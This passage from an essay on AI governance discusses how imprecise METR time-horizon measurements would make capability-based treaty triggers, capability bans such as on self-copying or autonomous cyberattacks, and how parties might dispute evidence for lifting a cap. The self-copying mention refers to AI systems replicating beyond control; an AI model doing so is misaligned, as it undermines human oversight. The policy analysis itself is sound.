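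A test based on what AI systems can do would be imprecise. ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human completion times would change METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a treaty set its trigger at a time horizon of 40 hours, a system measured at 40 hours might have a true horizon as low as 17 hours or as high as 92. If time horizons double every four months, the trigger could come almost five months too early or too late.

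Finke also mentions limiting capabilities directly, such as by banning systems that can copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks without human help. In principle, these limits would need no separate condition for lifting them, because they would restrict only what is dangerous. But nobody has yet defined such capabilities in a way that companies could not evade.

Any condition based on evidence needs a rule for cases where the parties disagree about it. If the cap stays until every party is satisfied, a country that benefits from the cap has a reason to dispute good results. If the cap also has an end date, a country that wants to race can object to every proposal and wait for the cap to expire.
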